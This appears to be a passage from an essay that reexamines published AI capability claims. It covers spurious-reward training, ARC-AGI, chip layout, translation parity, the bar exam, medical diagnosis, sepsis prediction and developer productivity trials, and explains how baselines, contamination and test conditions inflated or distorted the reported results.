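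### Starting scores and test settings

Random rewards may also have looked better than they were because the untrained model's score was too low. Shao and colleagues measured it at 49.4%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3% for the same model on MATH-500, with settings chosen to suit that model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much such details matter. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The same model's score could vary by up to 15 points with the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Running one model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

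Researchers retested published models under common conditions, averaging ten runs on the smaller tests. For one group of models, Open-RS, the reported gains were 10 to 15 points over their starting model, which had already learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In the retest, the Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model, a difference well within random variation. Of the similar models tested, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks, reaching 37.0% on AIME 2024.

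Reinforcement learning did more for models without this earlier training. Depending on the method, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Alibaba's own tuned version scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues present that score as a success for ordinary instruction tuning, but Alibaba had also used reinforcement learning to make that version. One method, Oat-Zero, raised the AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 28.0% but the AIME 2025 score only from 8.7% to 8.8%, which suggests that part of its gain was specific to older questions.

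Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the seven, the starting score was so low that readers couldn't tell how much the training had helped. Some trained models did worse than the untrained model did in a proper test. Replacing the starting score in *Spurious Rewards* with 64.3% changes the result considerably:

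| Training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final score | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 70.8% | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Correct rewards | 78.5% | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |

On these figures, 30% of the gain from random rewards and 49% of the gain from correct rewards remain. If we use the 15.8-point gain announced in May, less than one point remains.

A reader objected in a published exchange that this mixes scores from two test setups. The settings that lifted the untrained model by 15 points might also lift the trained model by 15 points, leaving the gain from training unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that rerunning every model in one setup would be better, but said they had no access to the trained models. They also accepted the reader's milder conclusion that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims. They still argued that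 a gain anyone can get by changing the settings is poor evidence of better reasoning.

Shao's own team provided some of the best evidence for that point. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the original score by 19.4 points, to about 68.8%. That is 2 points below the result of training with random rewards, a difference that could easily be luck on a test of 500 questions. The team chose this prompt because it scored well, so its score may be slightly inflated. Training with correct rewards still scored almost 10 points higher than the prompt.

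Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, avoids the objection about mixed setups by scoring the same stored answers twice. Grading programs often look for the final answer inside a marker called a box. If an untrained model writes "The correct answer is B" and the trained model puts B in a box, some graders accept only the boxed answer. Lyu gave general multiple-choice questions to four pairs of models, each with a version from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with graders copied from public code, but 4.0 points with a grader that also read answers outside the box, so 82% of the apparent gain came from the format.

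Lyu wrote the second grader, which could have biased the result, but the format's share was still 77% when language models independently read a sample of the answers. The finding doesn't carry over to mathematics problems such as those in MATH-500, where both versions almost always used the box, so graders that looked only there missed little. It also doesn't carry over to a larger pair of models, trained with a different method, for which almost none of the gain came from format. The extra 15 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for Qwen on MATH-500 may therefore come more from prompts and other settings than from whether answers were boxed.

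### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers it had seen in training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of them correctly without seeing the full question. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of them exactly.

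This is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show that memorization caused the gains. To test that, Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as a chain of ten additions, multiplications and divisions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains. Wu and colleagues concluded that the original result was due to contamination rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics.

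That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. If clipping strengthens what a model is already likely to do, random rewards should fail on any problem where the right answer isn't already likely. A model may be likely to get a problem right because it memorised the answer or because it was trained on many similar problems. The new arithmetic problems differed from MATH-500 in both respects. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers alone wouldn't explain. According to Interconnects, Alibaba may have trained Qwen on versions of the test problems with different numbers.

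In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with misleading rewards. On MATH-500, the trained model assigned higher probability to the correct answers but lower probability to the text as a whole, as we might expect if it had come to rely on remembered answers. By copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one layer at a time, they traced the trigger for the correct answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests by turning certain neurons in those layers up or down.

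The experiment on the neurons shows that this part of the network helps produce the gain. It is weaker evidence that the gain comes from memory, because Yan and colleagues treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, and the model may have learned to solve some of those questions. The researchers also found a small gain on LiveMathBench. It came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, and they thought that better formatting or an ability the model already had might explain it.

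Memorization, code-writing and formatting could each account for part of the gain from random rewards. Even without knowing how much each contributed, a forecaster can see that large gains for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 were weak evidence of better reasoning.

Even so, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning works. Correct rewards beat random ones in nearly every comparison above, and they were the only kind that worked reliably on the new arithmetic. Tu and colleagues found that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared in fair comparisons, but they still describe the method as effective for mathematics and code. Most of these experiments used small models and little computing power, so they are a poor guide to what leading laboratories can achieve with far more.

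### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. The company reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. HRM beat much larger language models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that scored 34.5%. Sapient credited the model's brain-inspired design, in which one part of the network handles slow planning and another handles fast, detailed computation.

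The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM in August on puzzles it doesn't publish. The model scored 32%, about 79% of its original score. Some of the drop may be due to harder puzzles, since the foundation had not matched the difficulty of the two sets. The foundation called the result impressive for such a small model.

The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time. When it replaced the two-part network with a similarly sized transformer, the standard design behind language models, the score changed by only a few points. The score depended much more on having the model repeatedly revise its answer, a step that Sapient's paper had hardly discussed. Allowing a single revision added about 13 points.

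HRM had also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was tested on. The benchmark allows this because the answers to the test grids stay hidden, but it specializes HRM to those puzzles. When the foundation trained HRM only on the test puzzles' own examples, it still scored about 31% on the public set. The comparison with general-purpose language models, which had no such training, was therefore less fair than it looked.

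In October 2025 a researcher at Samsung published a simpler network that kept HRM's repeated revision but dropped its hierarchy. With 7 million parameters, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Forecasters would have been wrong to expect progress from brain-like hierarchies, but also wrong to dismiss HRM altogether, because repeated revision worked.

### Google's chip layouts

Sometimes the two sides disagree about what a fair rerun would be. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google used the method for its own AI chips and later named it AlphaChip.

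Critics said that Google's chip-design paper had not compared its method properly with existing software. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the method as closely as they could and tested it on public chip designs. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones, generally did better, as did a commercial tool. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made similar criticisms and added that Google's method had started from positions supplied by commercial software, which might have given it an advantage.

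Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not run their method as described. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips. The team had also used one-twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips, stopped some training too early, and tested older kinds of chip. Google's researchers denied that the starting positions mattered. They also pointed out that Google had used the layouts in several generations of its chips, and that the chipmaker MediaTek had adopted the method.

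The critics answered that a note in Google's public code said training without pre-training could match the published results on one design. Both sides had interests at stake. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Google's researchers were defending their own paper. *Nature* investigated, published an addendum with more details in 2024, and let the paper stand.

Google probably wouldn't have kept using the method if its layouts were bad, so the claim that it produces usable chips is well supported. It is much less clear whether the method beats the best older software, because a chip can work well even if simulated annealing would have produced a better one. A rerun could settle this if both sides agreed to use modern designs, equal computing time, practice runs for Google's system and full tuning for its rivals. But most modern chip designs are trade secrets,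 and the published comparisons used either Google's private designs or older public ones.

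## Rechecked comparisons with human performance

Many capability claims use a group of people as the baseline, and how well they do depends on who they are, which tools they can use, how long they have and what they earn for a good answer. SQuAD's human score, for example, came from online workers in a hurry. If people also judge the results, their ratings depend on how expert they are and whether they see single sentences or whole articles.

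### Chinese–English translation

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual online workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings of each.

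Hassan and colleagues followed the usual practice in their field and released their data. They also said that parity did not mean there were no errors, and that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects. Within months, two groups had used the data to challenge the parity claim.

One problem was that half of the test's 2,001 Chinese sentences were translations of English news, so Microsoft's system was turning them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that the half originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary. Five bilingual people ranked the translations, and they put the human version clearly ahead on text originally written in Chinese. The machine was slightly ahead on text originally written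 in English, but chance could explain that margin.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. When they analysed the originally Chinese sentences separately, the human translations scored about 5 points higher than the machine translations on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference. This is strong evidence against the parity claim because the raters and their scores were the same as before.

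Expertise also seemed to matter. Two of the five raters were professional translators, and they saw a much wider gap between the human and machine translations than the other three, who were language-technology researchers. With so few raters, though, the difference could reflect individual taste.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the effect of context. They asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations of news originally written in Chinese. Some raters compared both versions with the Chinese for accuracy, and others judged only the quality of the English.

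| What raters judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Raters can miss mistakes when they see single sentences instead of whole articles. In one article, the machine translation gave the same app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence, with one of those names, has little reason to object.

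When judging the accuracy of single sentences, even professional translators showed no significant preference between the human and machine versions. This is weak evidence of parity because it rests on 189 judgements, excluding ties, from two translators. If translators actually preferred the human version 55% of the time, a standard significance test with about 200 judgements would miss that preference roughly three times in four. Microsoft had far more ratings, but its definition of parity has the same flaw, because a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach.

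The two groups later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). One of the researchers checked human and machine translations of 150 sentences without knowing which were which, and found at least one error in 81 of the human translations and 118 of the machine translations.

They also ordered a second human translation from another agency, which edited its work heavily to make the English fluent. This version left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine translation and 22 for the first human version. When raters judged whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the second human version to the machine's by only 50% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether Microsoft's system passed a parity test might therefore have depended on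 which agency supplied the human translation.

By then, the organisers of WMT, the annual machine translation contest, had adopted two of the group's recommendations, using only text originally written in the source language and showing raters the surrounding document. An English–Czech system that had beaten the human translation at WMT in 2018 lost to it under the new rules in 2019.

Machines did catch up later, on tests that addressed most of these objections. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT evaluations in which experts marked each error. The human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged whole documents, and human translations were in the top group for only six of 15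 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten.

Not all of these human translations were good. Kim and colleagues report that the Chinese–English one came 12th of 16 in 2023 and had errors in 87% of its segments. Kocmi and colleagues note that theirs were not checked as a published book or a sworn translation would be. Human translators also kept a clear lead in some languages, scoring 87.5 on English–Icelandic against Gemini's 77.6. For widely used languages, though, the 2018 claim of parity looks about six years early, and anyone who took its rebuttal to mean that parity was far off would also have been wrong.

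### GPT-4 on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400.

The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not say where its figure came from. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that it matched a chart for the February sitting of a similar exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than other candidates. Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups:

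| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time candidates from official data, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On those assumptions, about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fall below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including those 30, so it outscores 32 of the 70 who pass, or about 46%.

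VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who originally tested GPT-4 rejected Martínez's conclusion. But all four rows can be correct, because they measure different things. To judge whether GPT-4 could pass, a reader needs only its score, which was 28 points above the usual pass mark. The bottom row is the most relevant for a comparison with working lawyers, and the February row is hard to justify for any purpose.

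The score held up better than the percentile. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% of answers right, compared with 75.7% in the original test. The essay score is less certain, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners. If they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile among July candidates.

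GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. Many people score near the middle of the range, so a few points can move a system past a large share of them. Forecasters should track scores where they can and treat percentiles with caution.

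By Martínez's method, the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. A rise from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile in one generation is still very large, and a forecaster who focused on the inflated 90th-percentile figure could have missed that the trend was real.

Even when a model's percentile is correct, its test score may not predict its real-world performance the way a person's score does, as Melanie Mitchell points out in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*. A person who writes a good bar exam essay can probably also interview a client, but GPT-4's exam result is no evidence that it can.

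### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In 2025, Microsoft reported that an AI system had diagnosed difficult medical cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers and invents plausible results for tests the file doesn't cover.

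Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, who debate what to do next. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

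Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3, which any customer could use. Microsoft's addition raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, though its cheaper version also cut the cost by more than two thirds.

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. In practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. It set no time limit but told them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

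Nori and colleagues gave two reasons for banning doctors from looking things up. The cases are online, so a doctor who searched for the symptoms might find the published answer. Search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability. Both reasons are sensible, and the AI system couldn't search either. But language models are trained on a great deal of medical writing, so the ban hinders doctors much more. Unpublished cases would have solved the first problem, because doctors could then have used reference works without finding the answer.

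Memorisation and grading errors are less convincing explanations for the gap. Memorisation is unlikely because the doctors worked on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems did slightly better on those than on the older ones. An AI grader marked the diagnoses, but when Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 of them, they disagreed with only five of its marks and thought four of those were too strict.

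The best of the 21 doctors diagnosed only 41% of the cases correctly. To match MAI-DxO, the average doctor would have had to be four times as accurate with reference works as without them, which seems unlikely for generalists working alone. The claim that MAI-DxO beats such doctors on these cases is therefore fairly safe, but the factor of four is not, because it depends on the doctors' specialty, tools and time.

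The result is also weak evidence about ordinary practice. The journal chooses cases because they are hard and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy. The test therefore couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there, which matters a great deal in a clinic where most patients have something minor. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The gap could be much smaller against a team that included the relevant specialist.

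### What a fair comparison needs

Readers can judge a human comparison only if the researchers describe the people and the conditions. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how AI developers report their tests, developers would report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI system's. Developers with no human comparison would explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

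Microsoft's diagnosis paper includes nearly all of this information, so its weaknesses are easy to find. Most benchmark papers include much less. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human test-takers.

The translation and bar exam disputes suggest two further requirements. Researchers should choose a comparison group that fits the claim, so a claim about lawyers should be based on a comparison with people who passed the bar. They should also check that their test can detect a meaningful difference before they treat a tie as evidence that the model matches humans.

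Contests avoid some of these problems because people and machines answer the same new questions by the same deadline, and the people have a reason to try hard. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, a bot beat nearly all the human entrants but not the best of them.

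## Trials in hospitals, software teams and other real use

Most benchmarks and contests measure what an AI system can do alone. In a hospital or a software company, people decide when to use the system, what to tell it and whether to follow its advice. A field trial tests the system with those people and their actual data. The best trials also measure an outcome, such as patient deaths or the time a job takes, and randomly assign who gets the system so that the groups are otherwise alike.

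A system can do worse in the field than on a benchmark for at least three reasons. The original claim may have been inflated, in which case the system should also do worse on new cases from the place where its developer tested it. The claim may have been right but the setting different, for example a hospital with sicker patients. Or people may use the system badly, in which case it should still do well alone on the same cases. The reason matters to forecasters because better user training or a better interface can close a gap caused by how people use the system, but not one caused by the system lacking the ability.

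### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Epic Systems, whose software keeps the medical records at more than half of US hospitals, offers a model meant to warn doctors early. The first version, released in 2018, gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5.

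Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published a test on about 38,500 stays in their own hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, so the retained share is 39% to 50%, depending on which end of Epic's range is used. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so doctors would have to examine eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation reports that doctors would need 109 examinations per case if they re-examined patients at every high score to find sepsis developing within the next four hours.

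An alert helps most when doctors haven't yet noticed the problem. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor was already treating, which is the same kind of leakage as predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs.

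Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They took 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital and changed only which of the model's predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
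| Those made before doctors ordered any test or treatment that suggested sepsis | 0.47 |

By the strictest measure, the model did no better than guessing. Some of the last drop in performance may have occurred because hospitals have less data about a patient early in a stay. But only those early predictions could have told doctors something new.

According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that the hospital had set a low threshold for alerts and that the researchers had ignored the tuning required before use. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would miss more cases and would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The hospital's threshold was also within the range that Epic recommended. Epic's better argument was a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The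 Michigan researchers had not measured deaths, and a model with a poor AUC might still save lives by making staff more watchful. But other changes in care could also explain the reduction.

The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure matches Kamran and colleagues' strictest count, and the highest matches the top of Epic's range. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Leakage had inflated the claim, but a hospital with simpler cases might still have come close to the advertised accuracy.

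In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was almost as high, at 0.80 to 0.90. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

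This time the developer's claim about accuracy held up, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The figures also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients at each site who became ill in their first hour, before the hospital had the blood count the model requires.

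### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans. A 2021 review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, considered 415 relevant studies that appeared between January and early October 2020, of which 62 passed a quality check. None of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Some might still have worked in a hospital, but no study had given doctors a good reason to use one.

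In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such models had learned. They followed several published papers in training networks on positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two sources, even in how the images were cropped, was therefore a clue to the diagnosis. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

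Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some pictures, but they often also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To check whether the letters affected the networks' output, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. This changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, much as pasting a watermark onto a picture of a car had changed its label to "horse".

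Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. The networks could also tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at other hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still do well at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. They tested their own versions of the published models, so the share may differ for the originals.

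### Medical advice from chatbots

In a trial published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues found that a chatbot can have the right medical knowledge and still fail to help the person using it (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues then gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

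| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Comparing them with the models alone may be a little unfair, because people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a longer list is more likely to include a right one. But shorter lists can't explain why the control group did better at naming a condition.

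Information was lost in both directions between people and the chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important details, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were right, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

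The users were only partly to blame. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to chatbots in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would ask for the missing details, so a good medical chatbot needs to do the same.

Tests without human users did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

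The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone really ill might try harder or panic. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones will probably score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether their users will benefit. Professionals have had similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI did not make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays and another in which it helped doctors only slightly with diagnosis, even though the AI did better alone in both.

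### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, AI companies were reporting rapid progress on coding benchmarks, and most programmers who used the tools believed they saved time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested that belief for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

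| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Because only 16 developers took part, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. After they had finished, the developers still thought AI had saved them time.

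Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that those with AI took about 21% less time. This result and METR's could both be right. The Google engineers did a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on large projects they already knew very well, which left less for AI to add.

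Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, including the projects' size and high standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence for the other ten. Several of the five were specific to this setting, so they warned against applying the result to other programmers or to later models. Inexperience with AI may not explain the slowdown, since 93% of the developers had used language models before, though only 44% had used Cursor.

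METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026, METR reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

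Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. The true saving is 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the remaining tasks would take 70 hours without AI, and the measured saving would be five hours, or about 7%.

METR made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, so they couldn't say how long each had taken. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

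The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

### Code that passes the tests but needs more work

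AI can score well on a coding benchmark and still save programmers little time if they have to rewrite what it produces. METR's study of SWE-bench repairs found that maintainers would reject many that had passed the grader, and measured how far the maintainers' decisions differed from the grader's. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written repairs by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. It mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which.

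The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, which shows how much their judgements vary. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks. If maintainers would accept a model's repairs on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that had passed the grader. The models' scores were on average 24 points lower than on the benchmark.

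Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the problem or broke other code, so counting them as successes inflated the benchmark score. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the automatic tests don't check. METR also gave each model a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR does not claim the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

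There is little evidence that the gap is growing. The share of repairs that maintainers would accept rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

### Slow trials and fast models

Good trials take time, and developers keep releasing new systems, so results can be out of date by the time they are published. Kamran and colleagues published their analysis of Epic's first sepsis model in 2024, about two years after the second version came out. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, 16 months before their paper appeared. Even METR's first developer trial, published in July 2025, a month after it ended, became outdated quickly. The participant who had held back tasks warned that it would be a mistake to cite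 it three months later.

A delay matters more when users switch tools quickly. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first model, so the old studies still applied to their patients. Programmers change tools much faster, and a result about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence of what they can do with current models.

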